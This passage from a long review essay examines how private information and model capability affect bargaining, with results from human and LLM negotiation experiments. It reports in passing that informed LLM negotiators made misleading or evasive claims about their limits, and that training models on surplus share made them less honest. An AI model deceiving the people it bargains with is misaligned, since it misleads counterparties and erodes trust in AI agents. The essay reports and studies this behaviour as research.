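A theorem by Matthew Jackson and colleagues suggests that knowing the total gain is enough to solve this problem when the parties can make offers for combinations of items. Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2023) illustrate it in *Beyond Dividing the Pie* with a buyer who values each of three machines at 50. The seller values them at 40, 90 and 40, so only the first and third should change hands, for a total gain of 20. The buyer knows the total but not the seller's values. He offers 30 for any one machine, 80 for any two and 130 for all three, so he would gain 20 from any of these deals. The only offer the seller can accept without a loss is 80 for the first and third machines.

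The buyer takes the whole gain here because he makes a final offer. If the two took turns making offers, they would divide the gain as they would with full information. If they could make offers on only one machine at a time, they would lose some worthwhile sales even though they knew the total.

Bochet and colleagues tested these predictions on 510 people at the University of Valencia. Pairs bargained by computer over three items, with each buyer's value and seller's cost drawn at random from 0 to 33. Some players knew only their own figures, some also knew the total gain, and some knew everything. In half of the versions, players could make offers for bundles of items.

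The theory predicts that players who know only their own figures will fail to trade items that would yield a gain of 8 or less, about a quarter of the range, as in Chatterjee and Samuelson's auction. These players traded 57% of such items, and players who knew everything traded 81%. Knowing only the total helped players who could offer bundles, who traded 72%, but did not help those who had to bargain item by item, who traded 54%.

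But more information reduced trade in the most valuable items. When the gain was above 15, players traded 91% of items if they knew only their own figures, 85% if they also knew the total and could offer bundles, and 79% if they knew everything. Players who knew how much was at stake argued more about their shares and were more willing to risk a breakdown. In a separate task, Bochet and colleagues measured players' willingness to take risks and to claim more than half of a sum. Both traits made failure more likely when players knew the total, but had little effect when they didn't.

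The gains on small items and the losses on large ones roughly cancelled out. Players captured between 75% and 82% of the available surplus in every version, and the differences between versions were not statistically significant. This result is a serious problem for the view that better knowledge mainly leads to better deals, at least for deals of this kind.

The players also used bundles less effectively than they could have. They usually offered single items first and bundles later, although selling one item early can break up a better package. When they did offer bundles, they demanded more for themselves.

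These trades were simpler than the owner's deal with the manufacturer because the players had to find out which items were worth selling for money, not which concessions to exchange. The theory is also limited. According to Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, economists have done little work on negotiations that combine several issues, money payments and private information about each issue, although mergers and labour contracts often involve all three.

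### Whether greater capability ends bargaining failure

If ignorance causes most failed deals, one might expect sufficiently capable AI systems to stop failing to reach them. They would know that a breakdown hurts both sides, and they could find a deal that both prefer. The online forum essay *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* disputes this by separating two kinds of problem.

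In a collective action problem, such as preserving a shared fishery, the parties agree on an outcome they all prefer but cannot trust each other to do their part. Greater capability can help. For example, AI systems might be able to inspect each other's code and commit to cooperating only if the others do.

In a bargaining problem, the parties disagree about which good outcome to choose. The workshop's owner may want 135 and its buyer 105, although both prefer either price to no sale. Making both more capable does not bring either closer to the price they want, because each also faces a more capable opponent.

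A breakdown can follow even if each side makes the best choice given what they believe. Suppose the owner can settle for 120 and gain 20, or commit herself to 135 before she knows what the buyer will demand. If he gives way, she gains 35, and otherwise nothing. Committing is worth the risk if she thinks the chance that he will give way is above 57% (20/35). He can make the same calculation about committing to 105. If both are confident enough, they commit to incompatible prices and lose the sale, which both regret.

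One proposed solution is to demand a fair price and refuse anything unfair. According to the essay, this prevents a breakdown only if the other side does the same or adjusts its demand in response. The other side may avoid adjusting because, like the fair party, it would invite exploitation if it were known to adjust.

Another proposal, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is to answer an unfair demand with counteroffers that get gradually worse for both sides until they reach a deal. Neither side gains by starting with a greedier demand, and the deal is wasteful but better than none. But a party that expects its opponent to back down may refuse to take part. If it took part, the opponent would know that a complete breakdown was no longer possible, and might demand more.

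The essay concludes that capable agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because a wider range of opponents will accept a fair demand than a greedy one. It argues only against treating this outcome as guaranteed.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* by considering private information. A bargainer who doesn't know the other side's limits has to weigh better terms against the risk of refusal, and sometimes the two sides' demands are incompatible, so bargaining fails. They argue that such failures come from the parties' incentives and not from a lack of ability, so general progress in AI may not remove them.

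The Valencia experiment gives this side of the dispute some support. Players who knew every value and cost still failed to realise about a fifth of the surplus. But these failures were linked to human attitudes to risk and fairness, which AI systems may not share.

Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem supports this view only in part. No bargaining rules can get around the theorem while values remain private, but a capable system might be able to make them less private. Hammond and colleagues discuss a proposal under which AI systems would verifiably disclose private information, on condition that doing so could not leave them worse off. They also suggest that AI systems could search more possible agreements, monitor compliance or act as mediators.

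They add that the parties may instead adopt AI systems to gain an advantage over each other. If a buyer's system could work out the owner's reservation value from her replies, while she could learn nothing about his, the system would complete sales that would otherwise have failed. But she would benefit only if a rival buyer or some other outside pressure made him offer more than the least she would accept.

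## Do AI negotiators turn knowledge of the other side into better terms?

Suppose the workshop's buyer sends an LLM to bargain for him and tells it that the owner would accept 105. This information helps him only if the LLM can still get a price near 105 after the owner asks for 135.

Researchers can test whether LLMs turn knowledge of the other side into better terms by adding a few lines about the other side to one negotiator's instructions and changing nothing else. The three views predict different results. If the party who knows more takes more, the informed negotiator should do better and its opponent worse. If the party who knows less can make its ignorance safe, or even useful, the informed negotiator should gain little and might lose. If better knowledge mainly leads to better deals, the two should gain more in total, especially when they negotiate several terms at once, as in the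 owner's deal with the lathe manufacturer.

### Reasoning about what the other side is thinking

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to reason about other people's beliefs, goals and intentions, which comes in levels. At level zero, the workshop's buyer predicts the owner's reply from the offers that sellers have accepted in the past, without thinking about her mind. At level one, he puts himself in her place and works out that she would refuse anything below 100. At level two, he considers that she is also trying to work out what he wants. He expects that if he opens at 118, she will conclude that the workshop is worth well over 118 to him, so he opens lower.

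In principle, there is no highest level of reasoning about an opponent's reasoning. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) explains that designers of negotiating programs can limit this reasoning to a fixed depth, which builds in the assumption that the opponent reasons less deeply than the program does. When two such programs negotiate with each other, that assumption is false for at least one of them.

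In *Negotiating with other minds*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2015) simulated players bargaining in a trading game called Colored Trails to measure how much each level of reasoning about other minds helps. The players took turns making offers without knowing each other's preferences. Level-one reasoning helped only a little, but level-two reasoning helped a great deal because a player could then consider what the other player would learn about its interests from its offers. In other simulations of the same game, reasoning about minds helped more when conditions kept changing, since past offers were then a poor guide to future ones.

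A list of the other side's priorities is only a level-one model. A negotiator who has only this list knows what the other side wants but not how the other side will interpret the negotiator's offers.

### Ten terms and a list of priorities

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave LLMs such a list. Two copies of the same LLM negotiated the sale of a car, one as the buyer and one as the seller. They had to settle ten terms: the price, delivery time, down payment, trade-in value, model, colour, interior, warranty, service plan and accessories.

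For each negotiation, the researchers randomly set how much each side cared about each term. These weights determined each side's score for any possible contract, from 0, where it would walk away, to 1, its ideal contract. An informed negotiator received a ranked list of what was critical, important or flexible for the other side, but not the exact weights. The researchers also instructed it to profit from using the list by demanding something in return for whatever the other side badly wanted, and by leaving the other side just enough to accept.

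The researchers ran 100 negotiations in each of four conditions:

| Who received the other side's priorities | Buyer's average score | Seller's average score | Total | Negotiations without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Only the buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Only the seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

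Informing only the seller raised the buyer's score by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the seller's loss is less than twice its standard error and could be. The evidence that the list failed to help the seller is therefore stronger than the evidence that it hurt the seller. Informing only the buyer changed each side's score by less than 0.02.

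The total rose by about 5% when both sides had a list, as the better-deals view predicts. But the averages seem to cover only negotiations that ended in a deal, as in the paper's second experiment. If failed negotiations count as zero, the total is 0.87 × 1.096 = 0.95 when neither side is informed, 0.99 when both are, and 0.78 × 1.120 = 0.87 when only the seller is. On this measure, informing only the seller left the two sides worse off overall than informing neither.

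The sellers had noticed the list. Cosentino and colleagues had another LLM read the reasoning each negotiator wrote before its messages. They counted a belief as correct if it identified one of the five things the other side cared about most and whether that side wanted more or less of it. By the middle of the negotiation, informed buyers were right more than 70% of the time. Informed sellers improved more slowly, but they too were right much more often than uninformed sellers. One informed buyer noted before making any offer that the seller wanted a high price, a sedan and an annual service plan, but cared little about the trade-in value or down payment, so the buyer could push on those.

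The informed negotiators were this accurate partly because their instructions contained the answers. LLMs that have to infer what the other side wants can make large errors. *Mind or Message?* (2026) reports 160 negotiations between LLMs. The negotiators almost always reached a deal but lost 20.5% of the value available to them together. In 76.6% of deals, they missed an issue on which their interests were perfectly aligned.

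The researchers then took the saved conversations, changed one factor at a time and asked the LLM what the other side wanted. When they changed only what was at stake for the LLM, its answer about the other side changed. Changing the conversation's tone or a label for the other side's status had much less effect. The LLMs were also better at predicting what their partner would say it believed than at working out the facts those beliefs were about.

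### Concessions that earned nothing in return

The informed sellers knew what the buyers wanted, so Cosentino and colleagues looked for the problem in the offers. They measured how far each new offer moved towards what the negotiator thought the other side wanted:

concession = sum of max(0, *d* × change in the offer).

The sum covers every term that the negotiator mentioned when reasoning about the other side. The change is a fraction of the term's range, and *d* is +1 if the negotiator thought the other side wanted more of the term and −1 if it thought the other side wanted less. They also measured whether the same offer helped the negotiator itself:

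own gain = average of *s* × change in the offer, over the negotiator's own top priorities,

where *s* is +1 if it wanted more of the term and −1 if it wanted less.

Suppose a seller's top two priorities are a high price and a low trade-in value, and it thinks the buyer wants a lower price. If the seller cuts the price by 0.2 of the range, its concession is (−1) × (−0.2) = 0.2. If it also cuts the trade-in value by 0.3, its own gain is (−0.2 + 0.3)/2 = 0.05. If it asks for nothing in return, its own gain is −0.2/2 = −0.1.

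A negotiator that trades well gains something for itself when it makes a concession. In the experiment, negotiators' own gains were typically close to zero or negative when they made an offer with a concession. The measure is rough, because it treats all of a negotiator's top priorities as equally important and so misses a good trade between its first priority and its third. But the final contracts also suggest poor trading. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service plans, buyers got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior got almost the same price as sellers who got their way, with an average difference of less than $1,000.

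When only one side was informed, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions. Sellers generally moved towards what they thought the buyers wanted, so they may have used the list mainly to decide what to give away.

Across 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price followed the first price either side proposed. How much the buyer or seller cared about price hardly mattered. The opening price probably didn't reflect the opener's priorities either, since those priorities should then have predicted the final price.

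Cosentino and colleagues then tried to correct the problem directly. Before each offer, both negotiators had to name a term to concede, a term to demand in return and the package that combined them. Among informed pairs, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals they did reach were no closer to being efficient. (A deal is efficient if no other contract would be better for one side without being worse for the other.)

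One exchange shows why. The buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a trade-in value of $7,000. The seller replied that it would include the accessories if the trade-in value went back to $5,000. Each proposal was a sensible trade, but the seller's undid the buyer's instead of building on it. Since both sides always used the template, the experiment doesn't show whether one side could have gained by using it alone.

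The main experiment used Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. When the researchers repeated it with DeepSeek-R1, informing only the seller had a similar effect. The buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016. The two models differed more as buyers. Qwen buyers tended to hold back what they thought the seller wanted, while DeepSeek buyers tended to give it. When only the DeepSeek buyer was informed, its own score fell slightly and the seller's rose, but both changes were small enough to be due to chance.

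### Newer models haggling over a single price

Both of these models date from 2025, and newer ones might make better use of what they know. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested five models available by May 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In a task simpler than buying a car, two copies of a model haggled over the price of an everyday item, such as a kilogram of rice, that was always worth more to the buyer than to the seller.

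In each of up to six rounds, both sides sent a message and a price at the same time. As in Chatterjee and Samuelson's procedure, compatible prices led to a sale halfway between them. An informed negotiator knew the other side's reservation value exactly. An uninformed one knew only the range it came from. The table gives each side's average share of the surplus, from 80 negotiations per model in each condition:

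| Model | Buyer's share, neither informed | Buyer's share, only buyer informed | Seller's share, neither informed | Seller's share, only seller informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.7% | 31.8% | 47.3% | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.7% | 35.1% | 45.8% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.0% | 36.9% | 51.0% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.0% | 33.4% | 56.0% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.4% | 34.5% | 59.6% | 41.7% |

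Every model's share fell by about 6 to 21 percentage points, as buyer and as seller, when it alone knew the other side's limit. Almost all the negotiations ended in a deal, so the informed side lost by agreeing to worse prices. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, human buyers earned about the same whether or not they alone were informed.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that the informed side gave way towards a demanding opening price from the uninformed side. (One passage in the paper says the uninformed side gave way, but the figures contradict it.) A possible reason is that a negotiator who knows both sides' limits can work out the fair price and opens near it, while one who doesn't know them opens further away and gains from meeting halfway. Schelling also saw an advantage in ignorance, but his informed party gives way because it has no better choice, whereas here the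 informed side knew that its opponent could accept much less.

The informed side also tried to mislead its opponent. GPT-5.2 rated the honesty of informed negotiators' claims about their own limits on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful, even at their own expense). A score of 1 meant misleading but technically true, and 2 meant withholding information without lying. When only one side was informed, its average score was between 1.01 and 1.26.

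The uninformed side was slightly trusting, with an average credulity score between 2.25 and 2.69, where 2 meant weighing the other side's claims critically and 3 meant tending to trust them. The informed side therefore had better information and an opponent fairly receptive to misleading claims, but it still got the worse price. The ratings deserve some caution because GPT-5.2 was one of the models tested.

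An older experiment, *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024), seems at first to find the opposite. Two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra took turns making offers, with the seller going first. When both knew each other's limits and were told to close the deal quickly, the seller got about 78% of the surplus. In Rubinstein's model, a first proposer gets this much if both sides have a discount factor of about 0.28. When only the buyer knew the other side's limit, they split the surplus about evenly.

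The buyer knew the seller's limit in both versions, but the seller knew the buyer's limit in only one. The comparison therefore shows that the seller did much better when it knew the buyer's limit. Deng and colleagues concluded that the buyer had exploited its advantage in information, but the comparison doesn't show what the buyer's knowledge was worth, because there was no version in which two hurried negotiators both lacked information.

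Even so, a seller gained from knowing more in this experiment, unlike the sellers in the newer ones. Differences in the model, the instructions or the procedure could be the reason. The procedure is a less likely explanation, because Miceli-Barone and colleagues tried alternating offers in a preliminary test and report results similar to those of their main experiment.

### What a stronger model adds

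Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) changed which model did the bargaining, whereas the experiments above changed what a model knew. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees, gave each a $100 budget and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude models then traded the employees' belongings on the company's messaging system for a week without consulting them again.

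Four copies of the market ran in parallel. In two, the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. One of the Opus-only markets was real, and the models in it made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then handed over the goods.

Anthropic compared the models on the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer. These differences are fairly large given the median price of $12. Both are statistically significant, but Anthropic notes that they may be overestimates if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities. In one case, one seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

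The employees didn't seem to notice the difference. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and deals by Opus averaged 4.05 while deals by Haiku averaged 4.06. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

Project Deal is good evidence that a more capable model can get better prices, but it can't show that a richer model of the world was the reason. Opus and Haiku differ in many ways, and both worked from the same interviews with the people they represented. Opus may have understood the other side better, or it may just have opened with better prices. It asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers showed interest, while Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35.

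Anthropic also found that sellers who had asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this difference disappeared when it controlled for their higher asking prices.

A stronger model may not have the same advantage against a model from another company. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on how many units the buyer would order and how much it would pay. Only the buyer knew whether average demand was 80 units or 40.

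When two copies of the same model bargained, more capable models created more value. The companies' best models achieved 98.9% of the possible surplus, and their weakest achieved 91.0%. The weakest models also made deals expected to lose money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, despite instructions to refuse such deals, while the best models never did. A capable negotiator therefore protects its user from some bad deals even if it has no advantage over its opponent.

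Between two OpenAI models, the stronger one got better terms. GPT-5-mini, the weaker model, got 35.2% of the surplus when it bought from GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.2 got 52.3% when it was the buyer. Between companies, more capable models did not reliably get better terms. Two copies of Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's best model, achieved nearly all of the possible surplus between them when they bargained with each other. But when Qwen3-Max sold to the best models from the other two companies, it kept only about 27% of the surplus. Google's Gemini-3-Pro got 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller against its two rivals. For each pair of companies, the buyer's share changed by 7 to 18 percentage points depending on which model was buying.

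The instructions also affected the split. Liang and Xu told both sides how patient each was supposed to be, expressed as discount factors. When copies of the same model bargained, the experimental conditions explained only about 15% of the variation in the split, and the discount factors accounted for 90% of that explained share. Most of what decided any particular negotiation therefore remains unknown. The study also doesn't show what the buyer's private information was worth, because the buyer always had it.

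### What separates knowing from using

In the car and grocery experiments, LLMs moved towards the other side's demands even though they had information about what it wanted or would accept. To get a price near 105 from an owner who asks for 135, an LLM has to treat her demand as negotiable.

AI negotiators can be just as bad at using what they know about their own position. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate the sale of a house. The seller would accept as little as $225,000, and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. The researchers varied how good each side's alternatives were and how urgently it needed a deal.

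GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six versions when it also had a description of the house and the local market. GPT-4.1-nano's median was $235,000 whether the seller was in a strong or a weak position. A seller under pressure to sell quickly should usually get less than one who can wait, although ignoring an alternative is not always a mistake, since in theory a weak outside option has no effect.

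In an earlier study, people bargained over the same house without these differences in strength and settled at about $230,000. Shah and colleagues had no human results for the six versions, so their experiment doesn't show how much better people would have used a strong position. They conclude that better models do not negotiate better, but results from four small models are weak evidence for this.

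A buyer with high demand has a reason to act as though its demand were low, because the seller will then expect less money. This rationale appeared in the written reasoning of the models that played buyers in Liang and Xu's study. Buyers with high demand imitated those with low demand at an average rate of 13.8% per negotiation, while the reverse happened at a rate of 1.3%. But impatient buyers, who in theory have the most reason to pretend, did so least.

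Cosentino and colleagues suggest that LLMs would need to plan over a whole sequence of offers, and that they might learn to do so through training that rewards the result of the negotiation instead of the quality of each message. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tried this kind of training on a small model, Qwen3-8B. They rewarded the model for its share of the surplus but not for deception.

The buyer trained in negotiations where it knew the seller's limit but the seller did not know the buyer's. Against an untrained seller, its share of the surplus rose by 34 to 37 percentage points, depending on the training method. When neither side knew the other's limit, the same training raised its share by only about 10 to 14 points. The larger gain suggests that the buyer had learned to use its information, though it may also reflect practice, since the buyer had trained only with that information.

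A seller trained in the same way raised prices by 35% to 47% of the surplus. With one training method, the average price was higher than the item was worth to the untrained buyer, so the buyer lost money by trading. As profits rose, honesty fell on the judge's scale of 0 to 4, by 0.35 points for the trained buyer and by up to 0.72 points for the trained seller.

The failure to use knowledge therefore doesn't seem to be a fixed limit of LLMs. A model trained to be a helpful assistant may give way because its training never rewarded holding firm, although these experiments don't test that explanation directly. Better bargaining also didn't lead to better deals. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a single model to play both roles against itself, prices generally moved in the seller's favour and fewer negotiations ended in a deal. When only one side was informed, the two sides together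 lost up to 14% of the available surplus compared with the untrained model.

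## How people fare when they bargain with an AI system

In the experiments so far, LLMs bargained with each other, but the workshop's owner is a person. She may be less generous to a machine than to a human buyer, credit it with knowledge it lacks, or lose track of a long list of terms that it can follow easily. If an AI system gets a better deal from her than a human buyer would, the reason may be that it knows more or calculates more consistently, or that she treats it differently because it is a machine.

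### Dividing a known sum

A study can rule out superior knowledge by using a bargaining task with no hidden information. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 78 participants at the University of Osaka bargain over 100 points. Both sides knew the sum and the rules. A third of the participants bargained with each other and the rest with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and all of them knew whether they faced a person or the AI. They played ten rounds and were paid 40 yen for each point they earned in one randomly chosen round.

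In each round, the first player made an offer. The second could refuse it and make a counteroffer, and the first could refuse that and make a final offer. If the second player refused the final offer, both got nothing. After each refusal, a point was worth 60% of its previous value to the first player and 40% of its previous value to the second.

A first player who cared only about points, and expected the same of the second player, would offer the second player 16. At the last stage, the first player could claim all 100 points. One stage earlier, waiting for those points is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60 to the first player, so the second player would have to offer 60 and could keep 40. At the start, those 40 points are worth 0.4 × 40 = 16 to the second player.

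Almost no one offered that little. When GPT-5.4's points had no effect on anyone's pay, 128 of its 130 opening offers were exactly 40. In another version, the points GPT-5.4 won could affect another participant's pay.

| | Person against person | Person against GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's points might pay another participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by a person | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Opening offers below 50 that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
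| Average result for a person who moved first | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
| Average result for a person who moved second | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |
| Rounds that ended without a deal | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |

Averaged over the two roles, people earned 44.7 points a round against each other and 46.5 against GPT-5.4. Playing GPT-5.4 raised their earnings as first players, because they offered it less and it accepted about as often as people did, but slightly lowered their earnings as second players. Rounds also failed less often with GPT-5.4, which helped, but the counts are small (11 failed rounds between people and 5 with GPT-5.4).

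GPT-5.4 did not calculate especially well. When its points had no effect on anyone's pay, it refused 20 opening offers, each time making a counteroffer that would have left it with less than the offer it refused. On average, it proposed to give the person 58 points and keep 42, which would have been worth about 17 after the delay. People did the same in all 18 of their refusals, whether by mistake or out of revenge.

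Teo (2026) argues in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* that LLMs play well-known games by recalling the textbook solution, whereas people have to work it out with limited mental effort. GPT-5.4's average counteroffer of 58 is close to the theoretical 60, but its opening offers of 40 and its refusals that reduce its own payoff differ from the textbook solution.

### Fairness towards a machine

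People in the Osaka experiment seem to have offered GPT-5.4 less because they cared less about being fair to it. They proposed an equal split in 27 of 130 opening offers to other people, but in 9 of 130 to GPT-5.4. Afterwards, those who bargained with GPT-5.4 reported less anger and disappointment than those who bargained with people. They were also slightly more likely to say they had tried to find the least the other side would accept.

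*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) reports a similar gap when each player had two opponents. When one opponent was labeled "Human" and the other "AI", human players' first proposals offered the one labeled "Human" 3.33 points on average and the one labeled "AI" 2.39, or 28% less. The gap did not shrink noticeably over ten rounds, and it also appeared in the agreements the groups reached.

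AI players in the same experiment also offered less to opponents labelled as AI, 2.58 points compared with 3.23, so human feelings about machines can't fully explain the lower offers. Players may have expected an AI opponent to accept less and lowered their offers as a tactic.

The workshop's buyer would keep whatever his LLM saved him, so a refusal would cost him money. When the points GPT-5.4 earned could go toward another participant's pay, people were no more generous in their opening offers, but they accepted nearly all of its low ones. This suggests that people resist an LLM less when it bargains for a person than when it bargains for nobody. The evidence is indirect, because Fu and colleagues told participants only that their own pay might depend on an AI agent's earnings and left them to infer that the same was true of others. Many participants said afterwards that the rule had little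 effect on their decisions.

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked what people consider appropriate when an LLM acts on someone's behalf. In their first experiment, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated how appropriate each whole-pound split of £10 would be when one side decides alone. Participants earned a bonus if their rating matched the most common one, so they had a reason to report the prevailing norm and not just their own opinion.

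People rated an equal split the most appropriate division whether a person or an LLM chose it. But they rated eight of the eleven divisions less appropriate when an LLM chose them than when a person did. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated an equal split about 0.2 lower when an LLM chose it.

In the second experiment, with 1,505 people in the United States, the recipient could refuse an offer, leaving both sides with nothing. Participants thought it no more appropriate to refuse a low offer from an LLM than one from a person. They found it more acceptable to refuse the LLM only when it offered 6 or more out of 10, possibly because they felt uneasy about profiting from a machine's mistake at the expense of the person behind it. They did not object to an LLM refusing an offer on someone's behalf.

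These ratings match the behaviour in Osaka, where people accepted low opening offers from GPT-5.4 about as often as from each other. But Niszczota and Antoniou cite work by Dvorak and colleagues (2025) in which people demanded more before accepting an offer from an LLM, and by Borthakur and colleagues (2025) in which they refused unfavourable offers from an AI system more often than from a person. The evidence that people offer less to machines is stronger than the evidence that they are less willing to accept machines' offers.

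### Expecting the machine to be clever

Being less generous makes people tougher opponents for an AI system, but respecting its abilities could make them easier ones. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, measured this respect with a three-player guessing game. Each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3.

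If everyone picked 50, the target would be about 33, so a player who foresaw this would pick a lower number. Players who expect the others to reason this way too should go lower still, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. A low number therefore suggests that a player expects the others to reason carefully.

The 72 students in the experiment chose numbers averaging 29 against other students and 23 against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. Most of the difference came from students who switched to 0, many of whom were among the strongest reasoners. They said they expected the LLMs to reason well and, to the researchers' surprise, to cooperate. Practice may explain some of the drop, because every student played several versions of the game against people before facing the LLMs.

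Both LLMs chose 50, so the students had greatly overestimated them. The mistake didn't hurt the students, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who choose 50. In a sale, though, the same mistake could cost the seller money. If the workshop's owner believes that the buyer's LLM has already worked out the least she would take, she may not bother to ask for 135.

Fu and colleagues describe scenario experiments by Shen and Jin (2024) in which consumers adjusted their counteroffers less when dealing with an algorithm than with a person, because they thought the algorithm's offers were more accurate and better informed. If this means that people challenge an algorithm's price less, an AI system could benefit from being thought knowledgeable, whether or not it is. In Tirole's model, by contrast, a buyer with a reputation for finding faults gets a smaller discount.

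### The same information, used differently

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the skill of people and AI systems by having them play the same games separately, so no person bargained with an AI system. First, 216 Americans traded coloured chips in groups of three. Groups of LLMs and groups of specially written statistical programs then played with the same starting chips and values.

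Every player started with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone. Chips of the other colours were worth between 10 cents and $1, depending on the player, and players knew only their own values. They took turns proposing trades, for nine turns in all. People received $4 plus whatever they gained by trading, and earned $12.24 on average over two games.

The statistical programs, called Bayesian agents, kept a probability for each set of chip values the other players might have. If a player refused to trade a red chip for a green one, the program ruled out every case in which a red chip was worth less than 50 cents to that player. It then proposed the exchange with the highest expected gain, allowing for the chance that nobody would accept. Each program built an explicit model of the other players, but it did so from exchanges and refusals that people could also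 see.

The Bayesian agents gained the most in every version of the game. In the simplest version, with two colours, they reached 74% of the highest possible total gain. Groups of GPT-4o gained about as much as groups of people, and groups of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gained less.

People and GPT-4o got similar totals in different ways. People tended to offer as many chips as they asked for, which looks fair but doesn't account for what the chips are worth to each side. LLMs often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and the other players usually accepted. Many of these proposals would have left the proposer worse off. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, and the other players frequently refused.

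These totals do not show who would come out ahead in a mixed group. A person would presumably do well against an LLM that gives five chips for one. The Bayesian agents might do worse against people than against each other, because they assume that a player accepts any exchange that brings a gain. Other Bayesian agents do, but a person might refuse a profitable exchange because the offer seems greedy, and the agent would then overestimate how much the person values the chips.

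Both LLMs date from 2024, so the experiment is poor evidence about current models. But the Bayesian agents gained their advantage by making better use of information that every player could see. That advantage grew with the number of colours, as people and LLMs made more choices they had reason to regret.

### Keeping track of many terms

The owner could compare packages in her head when she and the lathe manufacturer had only a delivery time and a warranty to settle. Seven terms with seven options each make more than 800,000 possible packages. In *From Overload to Convergence*, Parmar and Silpasuwanchai (2026) studied how people cope as the number of terms grows.

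The 32 participants, recruited from local universities and institutions, played tenants negotiating a lease with GPT-4 as the landlord. Each negotiation covered one, three, five or seven terms. Each side could see how many points every option was worth to itself but not to the other side. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to maximise its own points and not to compromise merely for fairness. Participants received about $10 and could earn a bonus of up to $30 for good results.

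One term was which utilities the rent would cover. The middle option gave the tenant 55 points and the landlord 65. Including all utilities and cleaning gave the tenant 100 and the landlord 35, which is 15 more in total. GPT-4, as the landlord, would agree to this only in return for something else, so the tenant had to find out which options on the other terms gave GPT-4 more points.

Participants' share of their maximum possible score held steady as the number of terms rose from one to three, fell sharply at five and fell again at seven. With more terms, they took longer to start each reply and returned more often to earlier proposals. The combined score of tenant and landlord did not change significantly with the number of terms, so GPT-4 may have gained some of what participants lost.

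The experiment included no human landlords, so it does not show that people cope worse with an AI system than with a person. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai cite a review of more than 300 papers that found a similar limit of about three issues when people bargain with each other. The limit may therefore come more from human attention than from anything specific to GPT-4, though an opponent without the same limit could exploit it.

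Participants then repeated the task with a display that estimated which options GPT-4 would accept. The display first treated all seven options for each term as equally likely. After every offer, it gave the most weight to the option GPT-4 had just proposed, less to the options next to it and least to the rest. It also accounted for how consistent GPT-4's earlier offers had been. Options that seemed acceptable to GPT-4 and were good for the tenant appeared in bright green. The display used only the conversation and the tenant's own points, so it gave participants no secret information.

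With the display, scores no longer fell significantly as the number of terms rose, and the combined score improved too. Deals were 12.4 points closer to an efficient result at seven terms, on a measure averaged across the terms, but only 0.09 points closer with a single term. This fits the better-deals view, because knowing more about what the other side wanted helped people without simply taking points from GPT-4.

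But everyone negotiated first without the display and then with it, so practice may account for part of the improvement. Practice would also help most in the longer negotiations, where people had the most to learn.

### When the person carries the risk

Supply contracts set several terms under uncertainty about the future. Fu and colleagues summarise a 2026 study by Chen and Huang in which people playing retailers negotiated a wholesale price and a quantity with LLMs playing suppliers. In most versions, the results resembled those of earlier experiments between people.

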